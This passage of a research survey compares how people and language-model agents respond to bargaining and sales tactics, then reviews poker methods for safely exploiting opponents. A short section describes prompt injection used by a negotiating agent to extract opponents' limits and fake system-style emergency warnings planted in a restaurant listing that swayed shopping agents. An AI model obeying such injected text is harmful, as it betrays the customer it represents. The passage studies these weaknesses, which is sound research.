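| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2 | Repeated, with messages | No lower |

People could also talk to the purely cooperative agents and still took advantage of them, so messages can't be the whole explanation. Those agents met each person only once, so they could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 played several rounds with the same person. It usually began by cooperating, but it punished defection for longer than people did. This difference could explain why people exploited the purely cooperative agents but not GPT-5.2, though no experiment has varied only the machine's ability to retaliate.

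Anwar and Georgalos did not have people play each other without messages, so we can't tell from their results whether chatting removed a bias against machines or these participants had none. They also ran the human pairs at a different university from the games in which people chatted with GPT-5.2.

The instructions may matter too. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the money a machine earned. It then tested the effect of this information in games where people could give up some of their own earnings to benefit a partner.

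People chose the generous option 30% of the time with a human partner and about 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person. The rate was 13% if the machine kept the money and 9% if nobody received it. When the instructions did not mention the machine's earnings, it was 14%, so many studies may have measured how people treat a partner they assume has no use for money. People may treat a program more like a human if they know it is bargaining for a company or a customer.

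Even when people cooperate with a machine as often as with a person, they may be following a different strategy. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that when players chatted before every round, 40% of those facing another person used tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. They found no tit-for-tat players among those facing GPT-5.2, where the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally. Someone who designed a counter-strategy from the human pairs would therefore expect retaliation that might not come. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had few occasions to retaliate, and some who seemed to cooperate unconditionally might have retaliated if it had defected.

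## Bargaining and sales tactics designed for people, used on language-model agents

Sellers and negotiators have long used tactics that rely on human habits, such as opening with an extreme price, labeling a product a best seller or warning that only two are left. These are counter-strategies because each exploits a predicted tendency of the other side. The other side may now be a language-model agent that shops or bargains for someone, and it may not have the same tendency.

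A sales tactic that exploits a human tendency may fail on a model that lacks that tendency. It may still work if the model shares the tendency, perhaps because it learned from human writing. The model may also have weaknesses of its own, which a seller who thinks only about people would never try to exploit. Finding out which of these applies requires testing the same tactic on both people and models. Most experiments tested only models, so they did not measure how well a tactic transfers from people to models.

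### People and models choosing between the same products

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested sales messages on both language-model agents and people. They gave the agents two product pages in a simulated online shop and told them to put the better product in the cart. The 50 pairs of products were similar in price and rating. In two-thirds of the trials, the researchers added a short message under one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" They tested 17 models and recruited 30 people online, who each made 50 choices among the same pairs and messages.

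The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for people and seven of the models.

| Buyer | Message added | Higher rating | Lower price | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +9.9 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o | +30.7 | +33.8 | +31.9 | −10.0 |
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +16.7 |
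| o3 | +7.7 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.4 | +64.7 | +30.2 | +5.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 | +20.6 | +34.3 | −21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +0.5 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +88.8 |

Suppose a seller's product wins half of these comparisons without a message, and adding one raises its share to about 60% with people, 63% with GPT-5 and 87% with Claude Sonnet 4. If each sale earns $10 and displaying the message costs $2 per visit, the message loses money with people, where it brings in an extra $0.99 per visit, but is profitable with Claude Sonnet 4, where it brings in an extra $3.72. A seller who tested the message only on people would therefore reject it and miss the profit from Claude Sonnet 4.

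Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more biased than people on every dimension they measured. But only eight of the 17 models responded to the messages more strongly than people did, and the other nine responded less. The messages had their largest average effect, 62 percentage points, on GPT-4o, but that figure comes from trials without human participants, in which both products had the same price and rating. The human figure is also imprecise, since it comes from only 30 people, who chose products without buying them.

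Some of the messages contained useful information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real discount, so a buyer who responds to it isn't making a mistake. But the most effective message called the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, and the agents couldn't check this claim.

### Scarcity claims and false endorsements

Sellers commonly hurry people into buying by warning that a product is about to run out, but this seems to do little when the buyer is a model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page of eight products and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The table gives a model's estimated chance of choosing a labelled product that it would have chosen 10% of the time without the label. The scarcity figures are derived from the published coefficients.

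| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few remaining | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The scarcity label had no statistically significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to buy. A seller who received the "Overall Pick" label, which signals the shop's own endorsement, could raise the price by 65% to 138%, depending on the model, without losing sales. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have responded differently to the same page.

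*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) estimates how large a price difference each type of sales claim is worth to an AI shopper. For headphones, a scarcity claim was worth 1.6% of the price and an appeal to authority about 19.8%. Claims about popularity were worth 0.7% when weak, 1.3% when moderate, 12.9% when strong and 21.4% when very strong. On a $100 pair, the strongest popularity claim would therefore offset a price increase of about $21.

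Yet the same agent preferred the product with the scarcity claim when prices were equal. A test of only equally priced products would have made the claim seem powerful, when it only broke ties. The study tested only one wording of the claim and did not measure its effect on people.

Other messages can work as tie-breakers. In the shop experiment by Cherep and colleagues, a message changed GPT-5's choices by 22 percentage points when two products had the same rating but different prices. When the prices were also equal, the effect rose to 53 points. For o3, it rose from 19 to 48. These models put price and rating first, but a seller whose product matches its rival on both can still influence them with a message.

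This may help explain why a model can act on a claim in one market and ignore it in another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that met a customer's requirements at the lowest price. Other agents represented the businesses. Some businesses invented awards, claimed to have 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants.

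GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom paid more to the businesses that made these claims. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had each shifted by about 30 percentage points in response to messages in the shop experiment. They had no instructions there about what the customer wanted, while in the simulated market they had specific requirements and a price to minimise. The false claims were also cruder than the shop's messages, so the clearer task may not fully explain why these two models resisted them.

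### Defaults and suggestions

A default is the option a person gets unless they choose another. Companies use defaults because people tend to accept them, and language models tend to accept them too. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game for which researchers had already collected human data.

The player picks one of several baskets, each containing hidden numbers of different prizes. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11, a basket with eight As and two Bs is worth 174. Uncovering one of the hidden numbers usually takes 2 points off the player's score, so a good player looks at a few before choosing. In some rounds, the game offers a default basket, which is the one with the most prizes, regardless of value.

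People took the default basket 51% of the time when the game did not point it out and 88% when it did. With the default pointed out, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it essentially every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

Suggestions produced a larger difference. When the game recommended a random basket at the start and revealed its most plentiful prize, people chose that basket 37% of the time, while the models chose it 62% to 99% of the time. This lowered some models' scores. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both scored 171 points. With one, people scored 172, but no model scored more than 159. Suggestions made after the player had chosen were less effective on some models than on people. People switched 34% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only about 14% of the time.

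Accepting an offered option can work well. The default basket was usually a good one, and four models that relied on it did no worse than people, earning 179.5 points compared with 174.9, though the difference was not statistically significant. The same habit would hurt a buyer if the seller chose the default for its own benefit.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models may have learned from human feedback to go along with what users seem to want. The resemblance to human behaviour doesn't show that the models learned this behaviour from human text, since a tendency to follow whatever the prompt emphasises could look the same.

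### Opening offers

Negotiators often open with a high or low number because it can anchor the bargaining, pulling later offers toward it. Several experiments suggest that anchors also work on models. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several issues at once and told some of them what the other side valued. Those agents considered this information early in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued.

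The researchers also made agents state what they wanted in return for each concession. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An agent can therefore describe a sensible bargaining strategy and still settle close to the other side's opening position.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated supply-contract negotiations, 1,080 opened by the buyer and 1,080 by the seller. The opening offers correlated with the final terms, but much less strongly when the seller went first. Buyers with different needs also opened with different offers, so those needs may explain part of the correlation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that agents buying a camera paid less on average if they made the first offer than if the seller did.

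None of these three experiments tested people with the same opening offers, so they don't show whether anchors affect models more than they affect people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a comparison of people and language models in bargaining games with several players. Groups of people and groups of models gained about the same total amount. The models offered larger concessions, which the other players usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more offers refused.

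A negotiator might therefore do well by letting a model make the offers. The anchoring results support the opposite tactic, making a favourable first offer. Which works better probably depends on how generous the model's own first offer is.

### Warmth and pressure

Friendliness and pressure are broader tactics, and the largest experiment on them was a competition. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 participants from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations, some over price alone and others over several issues, such as the terms of a lease or a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

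Warmer agents reached more deals. According to the published regression, an agent with a warmth score of 100 would reach a deal in about 73% of negotiations over a price, compared with 55% for an agent with a score of 0. In negotiations over several issues, it would earn an average of about 259 points more than the coldest agents, which earned about 1,200.

Warmth was useful mainly because it kept negotiations from failing. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmest agent would earn about 61 fewer points than the coldest, and the most dominant about 41 more than the least dominant. Someone who badly needs an agreement would be better off with a warm agent, but someone who can easily find another partner might prefer a dominant one.

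These effects are small. Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in points across all the multi-issue negotiations. The competition also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents. People's satisfaction ratings correlated with the agents' ratings (r = 0.54), which suggests that people and models rate similar behaviour favourably. Because the comparison covers only satisfaction, it doesn't show whether warmth won as many extra deals from people as it did from GPT-4o-mini.

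### Weaknesses that tactics for people would miss

One participant's agent in the competition used prompt injection, which means writing text that the other model treats as an instruction. This tactic would make no sense against a person, who would see a strange message and could ignore it. The agent got opposing agents to reveal what they were prepared to offer, then pushed back against anything worse. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%.

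In the simulated market, prompt injection worked on models that had resisted ordinary persuasion. Bansal and colleagues added false emergency warnings about competitors, written to look like system messages, to a restaurant's description. Gemini 2.5 Flash became noticeably more likely to pay that restaurant, and the weaker models often sent it all their payments.

A simpler weakness affected every model in the market. When several businesses sent proposals, the assistant agents accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, whose choices varied most, accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A business could gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price.

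Taking the first proposal does the customer no harm if all the proposals are equally good. It hurts the customer when a better offer arrives later, because the agent may already have paid. People also stop searching early, and the experiment had no human shoppers, so it can't show that this weakness is unique to models. But the weakness is easier to fix for a machine, since a market could hold back all proposals until a deadline.

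Some agents also gave away information that a buyer should protect. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products. Both sides could see the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. For a product with a list price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the buyer's budget would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 or $560.

Sellers often asked early for the buyer's budget, and many buyers revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure. When the budget was above the list price, four of the nine models sometimes agreed to pay more than the list price, even though they could see it. The other five, including GPT-4.1, o3 and both DeepSeek models, did not.

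Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with $850 can't pay $1,000. But Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with plenty of money tended to accept the first price within their budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. Salespeople ask human customers about their budgets too, but the experiment included no people, so it isn't clear whether the models handled the question worse than people would.

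### Stronger and weaker agents

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of tactic. In the cases that Zhu and colleagues compared, a weak model lost much more as a seller than as a buyer. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discount rose to 17.4% and the seller's revenue fell by 14%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%, so the buyer paid about 2% more.

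Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a December 2025 trial in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. NDTV reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Before the trading began, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted and how their agent should negotiate. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

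*Anthropic's Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*, an article on the website of the marketing firm TechWyse, says that stronger models got better results, which would fit the haggling experiments. The trial shows that agents can complete real trades for people, but not how well human bargaining tactics work against them, because agents bargained on both sides.

### Whether machine buyers are more rational

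The evidence for some tasks supports the common assumption that a machine will compare options carefully and ignore sales talk. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, newer models nearly always obeyed simple instructions about brand, colour or budget. In the simulated restaurant market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they received the three most suitable businesses to choose from.

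The same models made mistakes that a careful shopper would avoid. Allouah and colleagues showed agents products that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9% of the time. When the ratings differed by 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated product 29% of the time. The models made fewer errors when the differences were larger.

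Position on the page also affected which products the models chose, although it isn't a reliable sign of quality. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the middle columns of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 chose products in the left column much more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose those on the right. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row improved a product's chances about as much as halving its price.

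More choice could make the agents' decisions worse. In the market simulation, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses, even though a program can read 100 listings faster than a person can.

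In the basket game, some models were worse than people at deciding how many numbers to uncover. Without a default, people earned about 161 points, and random choice would have earned 150. GPT-4o Mini earned 143 because it spent too many points uncovering numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without uncovering any and earned 147. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as people.

Deciding whether to buy is a separate problem from choosing the best product. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) reports that current shopping agents often buy when people would hold back. An agent that compares products well may still be a good target for a seller who wants a quick sale.

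Models also respond more strongly than people to price and ratings, which can be excessive even if it looks rational. In the shop experiment, a modest difference in price or rating between two products could sway a model's choice nearly as much as a large one. A human shopper might give little weight to a slightly higher rating, but a seller dealing with such a model could gain more from it than from real improvements that the rating doesn't capture.

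### Changes of model and prompt

A tactic that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, but the official release favoured those in the top row. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost sales when the model changed. In the simulated market, false endorsements swayed GPT-4o but mostly did not sway GPT-4.1. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the exact preferences of current models.

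Prompts can change the results as much as a new version of the model can. In the shop experiment, telling a model that its user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the messages. Telling it that the user valued such recommendations made it follow them almost every time. Two customers' agents could therefore run on the same model and respond to the same page in opposite ways, and the seller normally can't see the instructions that cause the difference.

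Telling a model to avoid a bias doesn't always remove it. Allouah and colleagues found that telling models to ignore the position of products made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made the models more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained. The bias also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, so it didn't come from how the models read images.

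*AI Behavioral Science* (2026) argues that a model's apparent goals hold only for the contexts and prompts that researchers used to infer them. The same problem exists with people, but a software update can change the behavior of a whole population of agents in a day, which doesn't happen with human shoppers.

Tailoring a sales pitch to a particular model can still be worthwhile if it is easy to repeat. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI agent to rewrite one product's description to appeal more to a particular shopping model, without inventing features. They compared sales over 200 simulated purchases before and after the change. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the rest produced large gains, including an increase of 24 percentage points for a phone cover. The average gain was between 3 and 6 points, depending on the model.

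A seller can repeat such a test after every model update, much as the attackers in Go trained new adversaries against each new version of KataGo. Testing a sales tactic on people takes time and real customers, but anyone with access to a shopping model can try hundreds of descriptions on it before any customer sees the page.

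## Counter-strategies that limit the loss when the opponent changes

A poker player or negotiator may have to lose before learning that the opponent has changed, whereas a seller can keep testing a shopping model. Researchers have therefore looked for strategies that keep much of the profit from tailoring but lose only a limited amount when the opponent doesn't fit the model the strategy was tailored to.

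### Restricted Nash response

The restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced, is for a player whose model of the opponent is probably right but could be wrong. It changes the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The player never learns which. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this changed game is the counter-strategy. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

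If p is 0.75 for the person who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, the forced rounds make up three-quarters of the total, and rock in those rounds accounts for 30% of all the person's moves. In the free rounds, the person can play enough paper and scissors to bring every move to one third overall. That leaves no pattern to exploit, so the response is to play each move one third of the time. The same is true for any p below 5/6, where rock in the forced rounds alone would reach a third of all moves.

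Between p = 5/6 and p = 20/21, the free rounds are too few to offset the habit, so the response is to play rock one third of the time and paper two thirds. It wins 0.067 a round against the person and loses at most 0.33 a round to anyone else. Above 20/21, the response is to play paper every round.

A simpler compromise is to blend the two extremes, for example by playing paper in two-thirds of rounds and choosing uniformly at random in the rest. This also earns 0.067 a round from the person, but it loses 0.67 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. The blend still plays scissors one-ninth of the time, although scissors loses to this person on average. The restricted Nash response never plays scissors and plays rock three times as often as the blend, so it loses less to an opponent who always plays scissors.

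If one opponent in ten always plays scissors and the rest play like the person, always playing paper loses an average of 0.01 a round, while the restricted Nash response earns about 0.027. Always playing paper stops being profitable when one opponent in eleven always plays scissors, and the restricted Nash response stops being profitable when one in six does.

Johanson and colleagues proved that any strategy that does better against the model than a restricted Nash response is also more exploitable. They call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. They showed that for every p above zero, there is some ε for which a restricted Nash response is a best response to the model among all ε-safe strategies.

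The proof is short. Let ε be the response's own exploitability and v the value of the game. When the opponent is free, they do whatever hurts the response most, so the response earns

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε).

No other ε-safe strategy can earn more against the model than the response does. Such a strategy would still earn at least v − ε when the opponent was free, so it would earn more in total against the same opponent. That is impossible because the response is already a best response to that opponent.

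In 2004, McCracken and Bowling proposed choosing ε directly and searching for the best ε-safe strategy, but the computation was practical only for games like rock-paper-scissors. Computing a restricted Nash response requires only solving a modified game. For Johanson and colleagues' simplified version of limit hold'em, this took less than a day on one processor.

### The trade-off in poker

Johanson and colleagues computed responses to PsOpti4 and A80 for many values of p and plotted each response's exploitability and its profit against the model. Both curves rise steeply and then flatten, so a player can become far less exploitable by giving up a little profit. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) report that against a Leduc hold'em opponent that calls too often, the response at p = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's profit with 6% of its exploitability.

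Johanson and colleagues then repeated their tournament between poker programs, choosing p for each target so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets per hand. The table shows some of the results in millibets per hand, and the averages again cover all eight opponents.

| Strategy | PsOpti4 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | CFR5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 39 | 9 | 63 | 61 | −23 | 43 |
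| Restricted response to A60 | −17 | 582 | −22 | 37 | 39 | −45 | 78 |
| Restricted response to A80 | −7 | 22 | 293 | 11 | 12 | −29 | 46 |
| Restricted response to S1239 | 38 | 68 | 31 | 111 | 106 | −20 | 59 |
| Restricted response to S1399 | 31 | 66 | 29 | 105 | 112 | −24 | 58 |
| CFR5 | 36 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 0 | 56 |

The restricted responses lost 12 of 49 pairings against opponents other than their targets, compared with 42 for the best responses. Seven of the 12 losses were to CFR5, the near-equilibrium program, and none exceeded 45 millibets per hand. The worst loss for a best response was 701 millibets per hand.

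Against the weakest programs, the restricted responses won much less than the best responses. The restricted response to A60 won 582 from it, about a quarter of what the best response had won, though still six times as much as CFR5. Against S1239 and S1399, the restricted responses won almost as much as the best responses. The response to S1399 also won 105 from S1239, a very similar program, only 6 less than the response designed for S1239.

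A player therefore needs much less confidence about who the opponent is to use a restricted response than to use a best response. If the other seven opponents are equally likely, the restricted response to PsOpti4 does better than CFR5 when the chance of facing PsOpti4 is above about 31%, compared with 69% for the best response. For A60, the threshold falls from about 20% to 8%.

The limit of 100 millibets applies only in the simplified game. A strategy that groups cards together can have large weaknesses in the real game that don't exist in the simplified one, as local best response later showed for no-limit programs.

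The restricted responses also made a better team. When the UCB1 learning rule chose among four of them during a match, the team lost to none of the programs. Unlike the team of best responses, it also won more than CFR5 did against BluffBot and Monash BPP, two programs it had no models of.

### Relying on the model only where there are data

Using a single value of p assumes that the model is equally reliable in every situation. But poker records contain many examples of common situations, such as the first decision of a hand, and few or none of rare ones. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) therefore proposed the data-biased response, which sets a separate p for each situation.

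In one version, this probability is zero for a situation that never came up in the records and rises in equal steps to a chosen maximum at ten observations. If the maximum is 0.9 and the records contain four examples, the opponent has to follow the model 36% of the time in that situation. With no examples, the opponent can play freely, so the method computes a response that guards against the most damaging play. It therefore doesn't need to assume that the opponent always calls in unobserved situations.

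Johanson and Bowling tested this on a program similar to Orange, the aggressive near-equilibrium player. Even a perfect response in the simplified game could have won only 28 millibets per hand from it, so using a bad model could easily lose more than a good one would win. The data-biased responses did well with anything from 100 to a million observed hands. With 100 or 1,000 hands, they gained very little, but they became only slightly more exploitable except at the highest confidence setting. The target's games against itself were also somewhat useful as data, but games against a player that called and raised at random were more informative.

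Requiring several observations was important. A version that adopted the maximum after a single observation still fitted the model too closely and did worse against the real program. Waiting for ten observations avoided this problem, even with the maximum set to 1.

Another version sets the probability to n/(n + s), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. With s = 1, nine observations give a probability of 90%. Johanson and Bowling proved that this version has a Bayesian interpretation, in which the player combines the real observations with a prior belief worth at most s extra observations and chooses the strategy that does best under the least favourable belief of this kind.

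The Alberta group's 2009 counter-strategy to human players followed the same principle. A developer with records of human play could use this method directly, and the resulting strategy would play cautiously in situations the records didn't cover. It would still be vulnerable in common situations where people have a steady habit that the new opponent lacks, because the records would justify high confidence in that habit.

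More data may not fix a poor modelling method. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods are not guaranteed to converge to the opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy never changes, and proposes a method that does converge.

### Larger games

A restricted Nash response is normally computed by solving a modified version of the whole game, but no-limit hold'em is too large for that. Milec and colleagues therefore combined the method with limited look-ahead like DeepStack's, so that a program can compute a cautious counter-strategy as it plays and respond to a model of its opponent that it has just built.

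They also give a useful link between profit and risk. Apart from errors in the estimates,

exploitability ≤ gain × p / (1 − p),

where the gain is the profit against the model above the game's value. The reason is that the player could always choose an equilibrium strategy, so in the modified game the expected profit must at least cover the expected loss. At p = 0.5, the player risks no more than the gain, and at p = 0.9 no more than nine times the gain. In rock-paper-scissors at p = 5/6, the limit is 5 × 0.067 = 0.33, exactly what the response can lose. In Leduc hold'em, the real risk was usually far lower than the limit. At p = 0.5, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

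Looking only part of the way ahead makes it harder to measure how exploitable a counter-strategy is. Programs such as Libratus use a safe method of re-solving that assumes the new strategy should be no more exploitable than the old one. A counter-strategy is more exploitable by design, and Milec and colleagues show that the usual methods then overestimate or underestimate the increase. They solve this by keeping all the earlier parts of the current hand in the calculation, which is practical for poker, where hands are short, but not for long games such as Stratego.

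A version that computes an approximate best response won 1,774 milli-big-blinds per hand from a newer Slumbot, compared with 1,388 for local best response. It had access to Slumbot's actual strategy and has no protection against a wrong model. The result shows how much a tailored strategy could gain in a full-sized game, but not how much of that gain a cautious strategy would keep.

### Inferring the opponent from past hands

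A program can also start without a model of its opponent and build one during play. AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues presented in May 2026, does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. One part of the network summarises each completed hand against the current opponent, including any cards revealed. Another part combines these summaries, and the program bases its play on the result, its own cards and the betting in the current hand.

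The program trained against three groups of opponents: the strongest of its past versions, a wider selection of older versions, and weak players that the researchers had written by hand. In Leduc hold'em, it learned to win about 1.0 big blinds per hand from the weak players, while a similar program trained only by self-play and without access to earlier hands won about 0.5.

To find out how much the earlier hands contributed, Murgoci and colleagues hid them from the trained program. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column is the average that a perfect response to each opponent would win.

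| Weak opponents in Leduc | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Perfect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight used in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Twelve new ones | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

About half of the program's winnings depended on seeing earlier hands. The benefit was at least as large against opponents it had not trained against, so it had not simply memorised the eight training opponents. In Kuhn poker, a smaller game with three cards, hiding earlier hands reduced winnings against the training opponents from 0.38 to 0.09.

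AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, which is a good result for a program that wins so much from weak players. The result doesn't measure how exploitable the program is, however, because a fixed equilibrium strategy doesn't punish frequency mistakes.

The weak opponents were also easy to figure out. Each followed a table of fixed probabilities, such as raising 95% of the time or folding 95% of the time when it could, and none reacted to what AlphaExploitem did. One of the new opponents in Kuhn poker switched between two styles, but only every 50 hands, regardless of how the match was going. The older versions used in training could adapt, which may have taught the program some caution, but Murgoci and colleagues say they did not evaluate it against changing opponents.

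### Opponents that feign a weakness

An opponent that understands a learning program can mislead it. In the earlier example of a poker hand that beats only a bluff, the opponent could stop bluffing for a few hundred hands. A program that learns from those hands would start to fold every time. The opponent could then bluff with every weak hand and take a pot of 8 small bets each time.

The opponent loses very little by setting up the deception. If the program begins with equilibrium play, the opponent's bluffs and checks earn the same on average, so the opponent loses nothing by giving up the bluffs.

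*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) limits this danger by having the player risk only what they have gained, on average, from the opponent's mistakes. The player starts with an equilibrium strategy. If the opponent makes a mistake that loses money on average even against that strategy, the player's expected total rises above the game's value, and the player can risk the surplus. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the method in terms of ε. The player computes the best ε-safe response to a model of the opponent and changes ε as the match goes on.

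Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to all the others. If the opponent chose it once, a player choosing evenly among rock, paper and scissors would win 1 point. The player could then risk that point by choosing paper for one round, or by playing the mixture of rock and paper for three rounds. If the opponent took advantage, the player would fall back to zero on average and return to uniform play. The player has to count expected winnings rather than actual ones, because an actual win may come from luck and not from the opponent's mistake.

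Under this rule, an opponent gains nothing by feigning weakness. An opponent who stops bluffing gives nothing away, so the player has no surplus to risk by folding more. An opponent who folds the best possible hand does give something away, but can win back at most what the fold lost. However, the rule also makes the player ignore many real weaknesses. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, uniform play never builds up a surplus, so the player can never exploit even an opponent who always plays rock.

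The rule also requires knowing an equilibrium, so researchers have mainly applied it to small games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, adapt it to programs that have only an approximate equilibrium. They replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the program's own strategy. This lowers the guarantee but lets the program use the rule in games that nobody has solved.

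### Checking each strategy before using it

Li and Huang accept a small expected loss per hand in exchange for being able to exploit more kinds of weakness. Their program works as follows:

1. Start with an equilibrium strategy and count the opponent's actions in broad types of situation.
2. Treat a difference from equilibrium as real only when the statistical evidence clearly supports it, and assume the smallest difference consistent with that evidence.
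3. Compute a cautious response to the resulting model, much like a data-biased response.
4. Calculate exactly how much the worst possible opponent would win from this response. If the amount is above a fixed budget, discard the response and try one that relies less on the model.

The calculation in the last step doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the profit but can't push the expected loss above the budget. In Leduc hold'em, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the program gained 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play by the end of the matches, averaged over 24 flawed opponents. A strategy that used the same model but alternated between a best response and an equilibrium strategy gained slightly more, 0.227, but could lose up to 2.04 chips per hand.

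Li and Huang also tested their program against an opponent that faked a weakness and then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. Without the budget, it lost 1.25, and more than 3 on its worst hands.

The program's caution made it slow to notice small weaknesses. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when an equilibrium player would take it 10% of the time, confirming the difference takes about 1,000 observations of that type of situation. A match of 800 hands provided only tens of these observations. Among 12 opponents that made small errors across many decisions, a version of the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000, but a human opponent would rarely play that long.

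Observations are harder to get in real poker, where players usually see each other's cards only if neither folds. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of this hidden behaviour a player can observe without giving up a guaranteed minimum payoff. The exact check in the last step took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc but would be impractical in full-sized games such as no-limit hold'em.

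### Training against a population

All the methods so far try to profit from a particular opponent. Another approach is to make an agent harder to exploit by training it against many opponents, each of which is learning to beat it. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this in two simple games. They alternated between training the main agent against all the opponents and training the opponents against the main agent. They then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries to defeat it.

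In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. An agent trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. When an agent trained against a population of 80 opponents instead, an adversary needed nearly twice as many steps to beat it.

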